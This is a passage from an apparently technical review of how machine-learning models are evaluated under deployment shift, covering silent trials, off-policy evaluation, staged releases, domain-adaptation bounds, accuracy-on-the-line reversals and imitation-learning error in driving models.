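For the pneumonia model, this claim could mean that changing a patient's asthma entry changes the prediction, or that the model would be less accurate without the entry. The first version is easy to falsify. A tester can switch the entry for each of the 4,352 test patients, leave everything else the same and compare the predictions. If none changes, that version is false. This test works for a neural network as well as for an additive model, and it uses only observed behaviour, which some researchers think is enough. The second version needs a different test, because other features might make up for the missing entry.

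The rule learner, logistic regression, the additive model and Lengerich and colleagues' reanalysis all associated asthma with a lower risk, so the pattern does not depend on one method. But the evidence is narrow, because all these models learned from American hospital patients of the late 1980s. A model trained elsewhere might not share the pattern. As with flu vaccination, adding a feature such as the time to treatment could weaken or reverse the association.

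On its own, the claim implies only that the model will rate asthmatic patients as lower risk than otherwise similar patients wherever a hospital uses it, not that those ratings will be wrong. Predicting a failure also requires the doctors' explanation of why these patients survived. Together, the claim and the explanation imply that asthmatic patients sent home will die more often than the model predicts, while those admitted and treated as before will not. If a study of patients treated at home contradicted this forecast, the doctors' explanation might be wrong even if the claim about the model was correct.

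## The view that a model should be tried under deployment conditions

Only a study of patients treated at home could test the forecast about asthmatic patients. Supporters of a fifth view apply this reasoning to models in general. They hold that the evidence that matters is how a model behaves in realistic conditions and the consequences of that behaviour, whether or not anyone can explain the model.

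An ordinary test can leave out much of what matters in deployment. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a randomised trial in which people used language models to identify a medical condition. Given complete descriptions written by doctors, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. Their accuracy was 83% when patients wrote the queries and 64% when the exchange ran over several turns. People who used the models and then decided for themselves were right 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

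Raman and colleagues attribute 31 of the 61 lost points to differences between the benchmark's queries and real conversations, which a better benchmark could include. They attribute the other 30 to what people do with the answers, and argue that only studies of real use can measure this effect. They don't expect the same numbers in other settings.

### The argument that running the model is enough

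Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that black-box interaction, the freedom to run the model on any input, is both necessary and sufficient for trusting a model, and that interpretability is neither. For Shen, trusting a model means expecting it to meet a *contract*, which specifies the cases, the tasks and what counts as success. A hospital's contract might be that 99% of the patients the model calls low-risk survive at home. The evidence consists of *behaviour certificates*, each pairing an observation with a conclusion about what the model will do.

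He then ranks how much access a person has to a model:

- At level 0, the person does not know that the model exists.
- At level 1, the person knows about it but can run it only in limited ways.
- At level 2, the person can run it at will without seeing inside.
- At level 3, the person can also see how it works.

A contract concerns only behaviour, and someone at level 2 can observe the model's behaviour on any case, so level 2 is enough without level 3. Shen accepts that knowing the internals can suffice for a simple model with a simple contract. He thinks it is not enough for larger models, just as engineers still test long programs they have already read. He recalls the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned about code he had proved correct but never tried.

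Shen also concedes that black-box testing needs plenty of data and a clear contract, and that a person who understands a model can sometimes spot a flaw without either. For example, if an image model recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, it will probably miss sauce without a spoon. He finds interpretability most useful for negative findings like this one, and doubts that reassuring findings can ever replace a test.

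The argument for sufficiency is incomplete where feedback matters. Level 2 access would have let the Pittsburgh team obtain a prediction for any asthmatic patient, but not learn whether that patient would survive at home. Someone still has to find out what happens when people act on a model's outputs, and the available methods differ mainly in how much of this they include.

### Tests split by date or site

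The smallest step towards realistic testing is to test on the latest year of data, or on a hospital left out of training, instead of a random sample. Suppose a model trained on records from 2019 to 2023 gets 5% of held-out cases from those years wrong and 7% of cases from 2024. Apart from sampling error, the extra two percentage points estimate the effect of one year's shift, which belongs to the R_Q − R_P term in the earlier breakdown of the gap.

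A test on existing records covers only the places and years in those records. *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission* describes a warning system validated on records from several hospitals, and cautions that it may do worse in live use, where the mix of patients, data quality and staff practices can differ. Such a test is also open-loop, meaning the model's predictions don't affect the data it is tested on, so it cannot measure feedback.

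### Designed stress tests

Testers can also design stress tests for difficulties they expect in use. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, tested models on pixelated photographs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) calls for tests on images badly distorted by metal, and on anatomy unlike anything in the training data, before a system's outputs can influence care.

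Small test sets can reveal large faults. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested two small language models on three tasks, with 30 cases each, and repeated the tests with different instructions. One task was to answer from supplied documents and cite them properly. Adding some general-purpose rules to the user's prompt cut one model's passes on this task from 26 to 9. Commey does not present these figures as estimates of reliability in use.

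A stress test measures the error rate on one kind of case, but the effect of those cases on R_Q − R_P also depends on how common they are. Suppose a model errs on 45% of images that contain metal and 5% of the rest. If metal appears in 1% of future images, it adds 0.4 points to the overall error rate, and if it appears in 10%, it adds 4 points. The test cannot show which frequency is closer to the truth, and it cannot find a fault that nobody thought to test for.

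### Closed-loop simulators

Developers can include feedback without exposing anyone to the model by writing a simulator, a program that imitates how the world responds to the model's actions. After each action, the simulator works out the next situation and the model acts again, until the run ends. Comparing the model's score in these runs with its score on recorded cases from the same simulated world gives an estimate of the feedback part, R_D(f) − R_Q. A simulator can also produce rare events, such as a child running into the road, as often as developers need.

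An estimate from a simulated trial is only as good as the simulator's imitation of deployment. *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Apostolopoulos, 2021) describes a simple simulator that a Facebook team built to study what the site should do after a failed login. It drew imaginary users at random, and the site's choice affected each user's next state. The team used it to compare ways of collecting training data. It could not have predicted how real users would respond, because the imaginary users' responses came from arbitrary random numbers. A driving simulator's predictions also depend on how closely it imitates real conditions, so they need checking against results from the road.

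### Estimates from logged decisions

In *off-policy evaluation*, researchers use records of past decisions to estimate what a different *policy*, or rule for choosing, would have achieved. It works if the old policy chose partly at random and somebody recorded the probability of each choice.

Suppose an old policy chose between A and B in 1,000 cases, with a 0.2 probability of choosing B each time. It chose B in 200 cases, and 60 of those succeeded. To estimate how a policy that always chooses B would do, the analyst multiplies the number of B successes by 1/0.2 = 5, because each case that received B represents five that could have. The estimated success rate is (60 × 5)/1,000 = 0.30.

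The general formula is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where n is the number of cases, xᵢ is a case, aᵢ is the action the old policy took and rᵢ is the result, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The old policy took that action with probability p, and the new one would take it with probability π. For a policy that always chooses B, π is 1 in the cases that received B and 0 in the others.

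Here the weighted estimate equals the plain success rate, 60 out of 200. The weights matter when the old policy chose B more often for some cases than for others. Suppose half the cases were easy and half were hard, and the old policy chose B with probability 0.3 for the easy ones and 0.1 for the hard ones. B then went to about 150 easy cases, with 54 successes, and about 50 hard ones, with 6 successes. The plain rate is still 0.30, but the weighted total is 54/0.3 + 6/0.1 = 240, which gives an estimate of 0.24. The weighted estimate is the better forecast because a policy that always chose B would use it on as many hard cases as easy ones.

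Using old records makes the estimate less precise. In the first example, the 95% margin is about ±0.075, compared with ±0.03 if B had been tried in all 1,000 cases.

The method fails for an option that the old policy never chose. Its probability is 0, so the formula would divide by 0, and the records are compatible with any success rate from 0% to 100%. The method is hardly more reliable for an option chosen with a probability of 0.001. Such an option would appear about once in 1,000 cases, and that single case would move the estimate from 0 to 1. The pneumonia database contained only inpatients, so no weighting could have turned it into evidence about treatment at home.

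Effects that build up over time cause a different problem, because the analyst has to multiply the probabilities of successive decisions. Three choices of B in a row have a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, so about 8 records in 1,000 match the new policy and each counts 125 times. With six choices the probability is 0.000064, and 1,000 records would probably contain no match.

The effects of decisions can also build up across people. Suppose a navigation app sends one driver in five down a side road after a concert, and 60 of those 200 drivers get home within half an hour. The estimate for sending everyone that way is again 0.30, even though that would jam the side road. The formula assumes that each outcome depends only on the decision made in that case. It therefore measures immediate feedback for the population in the records, but misses slower feedback and any later distribution shift.

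The Facebook team's problem suited this method because 80% of its login sequences had only one step. After a failed login, the site could send a recovery code, which costs money, or ask the user to try again. For three weeks it chose between them at random, with equal probability. The team trained new policies on these records, ranked them with a refined version of the weighted estimate, and tried the best one on live users for a month. Compared with always asking for another attempt, the new policy raised the number of daily active users by 1.50% and the cost of codes by 70.3%, while the system already in use raised them by 1.35% and 81.1%.

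Apostolopoulos does not report the offline estimates alongside the live results, so the study shows that the process found a good policy but not how accurate the estimates were. It also shows that choosing at random can lose users. When the team later ran the random policy alongside the new one, the random policy produced about 0.7% fewer monthly users.

### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, a model runs on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people handling those cases. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence in context* that the procedure is also called "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". The tester stores each prediction as the case arrives and compares it with what happens later. For example, *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a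 model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicted, at admission, how long each of 1,052 hospital stays would last, with results totalled monthly for six months.

The error rate in a silent trial is a direct estimate of R_Q, and subtracting the error rate on matched data gives the effect of shift. That effect includes faults in how the data reach the model, which a test on prepared records can easily miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a case from Toronto in which a model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50, the same as guessing, on 523 kidneys scanned during a silent trial in 2020. At its chosen cutoff, it labelled every kidney in the trial as obstructed.

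The team first suspected the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the obstruction raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.91 to 0.92. The second trial was necessary because the team had found the fix by experimenting on data from the first.

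A more recent paper, *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested a system of several language-model components that read cancer patients' notes for harmful immune reactions to their drugs. Performance was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the system finds most of the real reactions and raises few false alarms. On 263 stored notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current reactions. When it ran silently on 884 live notes over three months in 2025, it scored 0.72 for current reactions and 0.79 for past ones.

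These figures are not strictly comparable, because the live scores also cover how severe a reaction was, whether the doctor blamed the drug and how certain the doctor was. A closer comparison is the score for identifying whether the doctor blamed the drug, which fell from 0.92–0.94 to 0.77. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the patients and in how doctors wrote their notes.

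A model's score does not always drop on live cases. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports that a model predicting the results of genetic tests had an AUC of 0.77 on new patients, compared with 0.76 on earlier records.

Hiding the model's outputs from clinicians makes a silent trial safe. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, notes that radiologists could not defer to outputs they never saw. But hiding the outputs also removes feedback, so R_D(f) − R_Q stays unknown. The asthma rule would have passed a silent trial, because doctors would have kept admitting asthmatic patients at once.

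Chatbots pose a further difficulty because a user's second message depends on the first reply. A silent model can answer each message, but the user is responding to replies it did not write. The same limit applies to *deployment simulation*, in which a new model writes the next response in recorded conversations with an earlier model. The results also go out of date. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new versions, organisations adjust their prompts and document collections change.

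### Staged release with a comparison group

In a *staged release*, a developer first lets the model affect a small share of cases, compares them with cases handled the old way, and expands its use only if the results are good. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends a silent phase, then a pilot of how staff use the system, then a study of patients' outcomes with a comparison group. It also recommends fixing rules in advance for suspending the system if its performance falls outside set limits.

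The comparison group should run at the same time, or a mild winter could look like an improvement. If the tester assigns cases to groups at random, and the model also makes hidden predictions for the comparison group, the trial directly measures the feedback part, R_D(f) − R_Q. The tester should also compare outcomes such as deaths, since errors and harm can move in opposite directions.

After their silent trial, Gallifant and colleagues moved closer to deployment conditions by having 17 research staff review notes with and without the system's help, in a randomised order. With its help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the odds of getting every label right rose by a factor of 1.45 (95% range 1.01 to 2.08). Accuracy on severity alone did not clearly change. The staff worked on 20 stored notes, so the study measured the effect on reviewers, not on patients.

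Releases without a comparison group are easier to run, but their results are harder to interpret. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed clinicians' use of a language model inside a health-record system for four and a half months, and scored each answer by whether the clinician accepted it. Acceptance shows that people find a system useful, which is necessary for it to do any good, but it does not show that patients benefit. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers thought notes written with a language model's help were better, although the model did not improve their decisions about which patients to test.

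Even a good trial can miss rare harms. If no serious harm occurs in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A clean record over 1,000 cases is consistent with a rate of about 3 in 1,000, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without serious harm. A small release can also miss feedback that appears only at scale, such as the congestion caused by giving every driver the same directions.

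| Method | New inputs | Feedback | Rare events | Harm possible during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by date or site | Only from recorded years and places | No | Only those on record | None |
| Designed stress tests | Those the tester builds | Usually none | Yes, if the tester thinks of them | None |
| Closed-loop simulator | Those the program can generate | As far as the program imitates it | Yes, on demand | None |
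| Logged decisions | No | Immediate effects only | Poor, with few cases and large weights | None from the estimate, some from random choices |
| Silent trial | Yes | No | Only those that occur during the trial | Very little |
| Staged release with comparison group | Yes | Yes, at the scale of the release | Only those that occur during the release | Yes, limited by its size |

A randomised trial of the pneumonia model could have exposed the danger of the asthma rule only by sending asthmatic patients home. Letting doctors overrule the model would have prevented most of the harm, but the trial would then have measured the doctors and the model together. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists overrides among the evidence that a system yields when staff review its outputs, and repeated overrides for asthmatic patients would still have pointed to the rule before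 anyone died because of it.

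## When does a score on matched data predict a score under shift?

Testing a model in deployment is slow and can hurt people, so developers want to know beforehand when a score on matched data is good enough. In the image experiments, accuracy on shifted data rose steadily with accuracy on matched data, but in the X-ray studies, networks with excellent matched scores relied on features that failed elsewhere. These findings are compatible if they come from different kinds of shift, and developers need to work out which kind a new case involves.

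### What theory allows

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit on error under shift, for classifiers with two possible answers. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the deployment distribution the target, T. Leaving sampling error aside, every classifier h in a class H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

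The left-hand side is the error rate on the target, which is R_Q in the earlier breakdown of the gap. The right-hand side has three parts:

- ε_S(h) is the error rate on the source, which a held-out test estimates.
- ½d(S, T) measures how far the two populations differ in ways that matter to H. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of source cases and some share of target cases. This term is the largest difference between those shares for any pair.
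- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if one rule works well in both places.

In the earlier X-ray example, a cloudy patch and a metal marker always appeared together in training. Suppose H contains only the patch rule and the marker rule, and that 30% of X-rays at a new hospital show one without the other. The two rules disagree on 0% of source cases and 30% of target cases, so the divergence term is 0.30. If the patch rule is always right, both rules have zero source error and λ is 0. The bound is 0 + 0.30 + 0 = 30% for both rules, although the marker rule errs on 30% of the new X-rays and the patch rule on none. The bound covers the worst rule in the class, and a developer cannot use it to determine which rule the model learned.

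A developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training another classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If the best classifier misclassifies 45% of each, the divergence term is 1 − (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.10. If it makes no mistakes, the term is 1 and the bound permits any error rate. With the network that identified the hospital system behind more than 99.9% of chest X-rays, the term would be close to 1.

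λ can't be estimated this way, because it includes an error rate on the target, which can't be measured without correct answers from deployment. As an extreme case, suppose that asthmatic patients with pneumonia always survived in hospital and always died at home, and that the recorded findings were the same in both places. The divergence would be zero, but λ would be large because no rule based on those findings could be right about both groups. Someone would have to record the deaths at home to discover this.

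The full version of the bound adds a term for estimating the divergence from samples:

4 √((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled cases from each population, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that its classifiers can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine features has a VC dimension of 10. With 100,000 unlabelled cases from each population and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 0.20, so the guarantee is loose even for a small model.

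A cleverer training method cannot remove the need for assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers methods that see labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. It proves that covariate shift, in which the right answer for each input stays the same, is not enough to guarantee success when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ.

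In one of their examples, source cases lie at the odd-numbered marks on a ruler and all have the label 0, while target cases lie at the even-numbered marks and all have the label 1. No position occurs in both sets, so no input changes its label. If the marks are close together, the two sets are spread almost identically, yet a cutoff that fits the source perfectly is wrong on almost every target case. The same paper shows that reweighting source cases to resemble the target can greatly improve results on one task and ruin them on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the source data.

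Real shifts may be less harmful than these theorems allow. Miller and colleagues point out that bounds of this kind limit how far the two accuracies can differ but do not predict the linear relationship between them.

### Where the line weakens

Miller and colleagues also looked for shifts where matched and shifted accuracy do not follow a clear line. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% matched accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The spread remained after they averaged each kind of model over ten training runs, so random seeds do not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strongly altering the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

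They suspected that images from the same slide or hospital were too alike, and simulated this by making many near-copies of a few CIFAR-10 pictures. Near-copies in the test set increased the variation under shift much more than near-copies in the training set did. A test of thousands of tissue images may therefore contain far fewer independent cases than it seems to.

The wildlife photographs were an intermediate case. The linear fit had an R² of 0.881 for pretrained models but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

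Experiments with artificial noise gave clearer evidence about the cause. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² fell to 0.44. When they instead used noise with the same *covariance* as the images, meaning its pixel values varied together as real pixels do, R² rose to 0.93.

Their theory predicts this difference. It represents two classes as bell-shaped clouds with spread σ in N dimensions, and considers linear classifiers. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction. With probability 1 − δ, a classifier's transformed accuracy under shift differs from α/γ times its transformed matched accuracy by at most

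(β / γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

If β/γσ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, this is 0.14 for 100 dimensions and 0.004 for 100,000. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction a given classifier relies on, so the movement hardly affects the classifier.

The result assumes that the shift changes the spread equally in every direction, but independent pixel noise does not do this to real images. Miller and colleagues also note that the relation between the two accuracies could be far from linear if an adversary who knew the models chose the direction of the shift.

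### Where the line reverses

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes conditions in which models that do better on matched data do worse under shift. The two main conditions are wrong labels in the training data and many *nuisance features*, which have no bearing on the right answer.

Sanyal and colleagues' simplest experiment uses 300 features, of which one is useful. The label is +1 or −1, and the useful feature is usually close to it. The other 299 are nuisance features, which vary around zero whatever the label. The researchers flip 20% of the training labels and train a logistic regression. For the shifted test, they move each nuisance feature by about 0.25 in whichever direction lowers the trained model's score. The matched and shifted tests both use correct labels.

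The useful feature predicts the opposite of the flipped labels, so the model can fit those labels only by memorising accidental patterns in the nuisance features. These patterns do little harm on matched data, because the nuisance features raise the score as often as they lower it and their effects largely cancel. Under the shift, the nuisance features all lower the score, so their effects add up.

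A simplified calculation shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose three models give the useful feature a weight of 1 but spread different weights over the nuisance features. The useful feature has a mean of +1 or −1 and a variance of 0.15, and each nuisance feature has a variance of 0.1. On matched data, the nuisance features add 0.1 times the sum of their squared weights to the variance of the score. The shift lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of those weights.

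| Nuisance features used | Size of each weight | Matched accuracy | Fall in score under shift | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 98.1% | 1.00 | 75.0% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 98.7% | 1.25 | 64.4% |
| 200 | 0.04 | 99.0% | 2.00 | 50.5% |

Many small weights do less harm than a few large ones on matched data but more under the shift. The last model labels almost every shifted case −1, so it is right about half the time.

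Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a model uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size, and a case has a positive score s. Let γ be the average push of the shift against those weights, and σ the random variation of the shift in each feature. If s is less than τγk, the shift turns the score negative with probability at least

1 − exp(−k(τγ − s/k)² / (2σ²M²))

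The probability approaches 1 as k grows. In the experiment, as the training set grew, it contained more flipped labels, and the model used more nuisance features to fit them. Accuracy rose on matched data but fell on shifted data. With no flipped labels, accuracy rose on both.

This shift was built against the trained model, which Miller and colleagues' theory rules out. When Sanyal and colleagues varied the shift's direction, the reversal appeared at angles of less than 45° from the worst direction, and the usual positive relation gradually returned towards 90°. A direction chosen at random among 299 features would usually be within about 7° of perpendicular to the worst direction. The linear case therefore does not show that an arbitrary new camera or hospital will reverse a ranking. A deliberate response to the model could reverse one, however, and the loan applicants in Perdomo and colleagues'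 simulation did respond to the model's weights.

When models learn a shortcut, a shift can also line up with what they have learned, even if no one designed it to. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on satellite images of five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images, the kind of site and the region of the world followed a fixed pairing, and they added label noise with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 networks and tested them on ordinary later images. Among networks that had memorised every noisy training label, higher matched accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when networks had not fully memorised the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

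So the shortcut alone did not reverse the ranking here, and the noise was extreme. Other reversals have appeared without such an artificial setup. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports inverse correlations on the tissue slides and on four of five other datasets. Teney and colleagues were responding to a large study by Wenzel and colleagues, which had found weak correlations on some datasets but never an inverse one. In the tissue-slide case, a developer who chose by matched score could discard the model that would have done best at the new hospital.

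### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts

The line might also look common because of the datasets researchers chose. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that a strong positive line should not appear when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the central condition, which is that the shortcut's relation to the label must reverse or become much weaker under the shift. If the relation persists, a model that uses the shortcut scores higher on both the matched and shifted tests.

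*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best methods designed for shift. The critique's explanation is that most such datasets contain no harmful shortcut for the special methods to remove. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the team found clean lines relating matched and shifted scores on many datasets in WILDS and another standard collection. The team recommends testing resistance to shortcuts on datasets without such a line.

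The critique is convincing about what a clean line can prove, but it provides little evidence of how often deployment brings a harmful shift, because it uses datasets picked for their lack of a line. The satellite models' steady ranking on later pictures is still good evidence of how models will rank on later satellite pictures.

A line relating matched accuracy to average shifted accuracy can also hide a reversal within the shifted test set. Suppose one model scores 60% on half of the shifted cases and 70% on the other half, and a model with better matched accuracy scores 50% and 90%. The second model has the higher average, 70% against 65%, but does worse on the first half. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets for groups of cases on which models with better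 matched accuracy tend to do worse. They found some that made up more than half of the test set, with correlations between matched and shifted accuracy as low as −0.9.

A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so it is more telling that the groups it found made sense. On chest X-rays, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest. A hospital would want to know this before choosing the model with the best average performance.

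Estimates made without labels are least reliable in these situations. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current methods of predicting performance under shift fail on datasets whose groups carry a strong shortcut. When the researchers instead grouped pictures by category, without such a shortcut, a method based on agreement between models ranked them well, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.92.

### Deciding a new case

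A score on matched data is most likely to rank models correctly under shift when the models were trained on the same data, their accuracies differ clearly, and the shift has a cause unrelated to the models, such as a later year or a new camera. Differences between models that the score does not capture matter more when the scores are close, or when the correct answer is correlated with hospital, region or treatment in the training data. The ranking is also less reliable when models have memorised label errors or when people have a reason to manipulate the inputs.

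Several of these conditions apply at once to language models used for work. The medical trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed shows that a benchmark can greatly overstate results in use. It doesn't show whether the model with the best benchmark score would also help people most. To find out, a tester would have to give several models the same real tasks and compare their ranking on the finished work with their ranking on the benchmark.

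Testing whether two classifiers keep their ranking under shift can require few labels. Suppose two models that answer yes or no disagree on 44 of 440 randomly chosen new scans. On the other 396 they are both right or both wrong, so an expert needs to label only the 44 to find out which model is ahead. If one model is right on 29 and the other on 15, the first leads by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5. Repeating this for a dozen models would show whether their ranking on matched data holds on the new scans, but estimating any model's accuracy would require labels for a random sample of all the scans.

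The tester should also compare the models separately on cases where a suspected shortcut would give the wrong answer, such as collapsed lungs not yet treated with a chest tube. If these are 2% of scans, a random sample of 440 will contain only about nine, so the tester has to seek out more.

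## How much does feedback change results in practice?

A sample of scans can show which of two models reads them better, because both models see the same scans. A fixed sample can't do this for models that steer a car or decide who gets treatment, because their actions affect which cases they see. The mathematics of feedback shows how bad the results can get in such uses, but there is less evidence of how bad they get in practice, and much of it comes from simulators.

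### What the theory assumes

In the worst case, the loss of a model that copies an expert grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues asked whether this is unavoidable. They proved that the loss grows only in proportion to the length if three assumptions hold:

1. The set of models that training can choose from includes one that behaves exactly like the expert.
2. The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
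3. The imitator uses the same parameters at every step, so whatever it learns from one step applies to the others.

Training also has to use the logarithmic loss, which is larger when the model gave the expert's action a lower probability. Language models are usually trained with this loss already.

The older argument works from the error rate per step to the chance that a run contains an error. Foster and colleagues limit that chance directly. Let ρ be the probability that the imitator and the expert disagree at least once during a run. Until the first disagreement they follow the same path, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control, and recordings of the expert are evidence about the imitator's own runs. A run with no disagreement costs nothing, and a run with one costs at most R, the most reward that a run can earn. The average loss is therefore at most Rρ. With n recordings and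 |Π| candidate models, it is at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Take 1,000 candidate models, 10,000 recordings, a reward of up to 1 per step and δ = 0.05. The bound is then 0.85 points of reward for a task of 100 steps and 1.7 for a task of 200.

The proof also suggests a more informative open-loop test, which is to count the recordings that contain any disagreement. If each recording has 100 steps, an imitator that agrees with the expert on 99% of steps may have disagreed once in every recording, or at every step of one recording in a hundred. ρ is 100% in the first case and 1% in the second. The test works for discrete actions such as key presses, but not for continuous ones such as steering angles, which almost never match exactly.

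Quadratic growth can return if an assumption fails. If the expert's actions are partly random, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the task's length, even when the imitator can question the expert. If no candidate model can match the expert, the remaining errors can compound over the whole task, as in the older bound. Human drivers probably violate both assumptions, since they don't react exactly the same way twice and they notice things that a camera misses.

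Foster and colleagues tested their theory with trained neural networks as experts and gave each imitator the same architecture as its expert, so the first assumption held. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total was the same for any task length. The loss did not grow noticeably with length when the imitator controlled a walking stick figure or played the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow when the imitator had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Longer strings seemed to need a more complex expert, so the task became harder to learn.

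*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a less encouraging result for tasks with |S| possible states and H steps, where an imitator learns from N runs. For any learning method, some task exists on which the loss is at least about |S|H²/N, even if the imitator controls the runs and asks the expert what to do in every state it reaches. In a state that never came up during learning, the imitator knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action would lead, and in the worst tasks every wrong guess loses reward for the rest of the run. Plain imitation of a consistent expert already achieves this rate, so asking the expert, as DAgger does, can't improve on it in the worst case.

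Ignoring constant factors, a task with 100 states and 100 steps takes a million runs to bring the loss down to one step. With 200 steps instead of 100, it takes four million.

This result may not conflict with DAgger's success in the racing game, because it assumes that what the imitator learns at one step doesn't help at another, and that mistakes may be impossible to undo. Foster and colleagues note that questioning the expert reduces the loss in this setting when the imitator can recover from mistakes. In the racing game, a kart that has drifted sideways can usually steer back.

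Rajaraman and colleagues also found that, even without that assumption, the loss grows no faster than H to the power 1.5 if the expert is consistent and the imitator knows exactly where each action leads. An accurate simulator can therefore help on tasks where asking the expert more questions would not.

### Driving scores from recordings and on simulated roads

Developers of self-driving cars have worked on this problem for decades. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes how some shifted and rotated recorded camera images, as if the car had drifted, and paired them with the steering that would bring it back. This was enough to stop errors from building up in lane-keeping. Others disturbed the controls during recording so that the human driver had to demonstrate how to recover, although this may be too dangerous on real roads.

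Even with such remedies, a developer needs to know whether the model that does best on recordings will also drive best. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested this with 45 models in the CARLA driving simulator. Two models with the same error on recordings could differ greatly in how well they drove. Choosing the recordings and the error measure carefully strengthened the correlation between error and driving performance.

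Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, point out that those tests used CARLA's two simplest towns. The tests measured driving only by whether the car reached its destination, and counted only steering predictions. Aich and colleagues used 36 longer routes, averaging 1.5 km, and judged 82 models mainly by CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. With penalties of 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, for example, a car that finishes its route but does each once scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

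The two error measures that had worked best in the 2018 study did worse here. One sorts steering into left, straight and right and counts mismatches with the human driver. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.22, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in score between models. The other counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the human's steering angle by more than 10%, and its correlation was 0.56.

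Aich and colleagues thought that models fail on the road mainly where they are uncertain, and that an average over uneventful recordings hides those moments. Their own measure works as follows:

1. Run the model several times on the same recorded moment, each time with a random part of the network switched off.
2. Measure how much its predictions vary between these runs, as an estimate of its uncertainty.
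3. Multiply the model's error at that moment by the uncertainty, raised to a chosen power.
4. Average over all moments, and combine several kinds of error with fitted weights.

The correlation rose to 0.69, and estimating uncertainty from several separate models raised it to 0.80. In tests on small physical vehicles, the weighted error tracked driving better than the other measures did in short staged scenes, but the unweighted error tracked the driving score better on longer outdoor routes.

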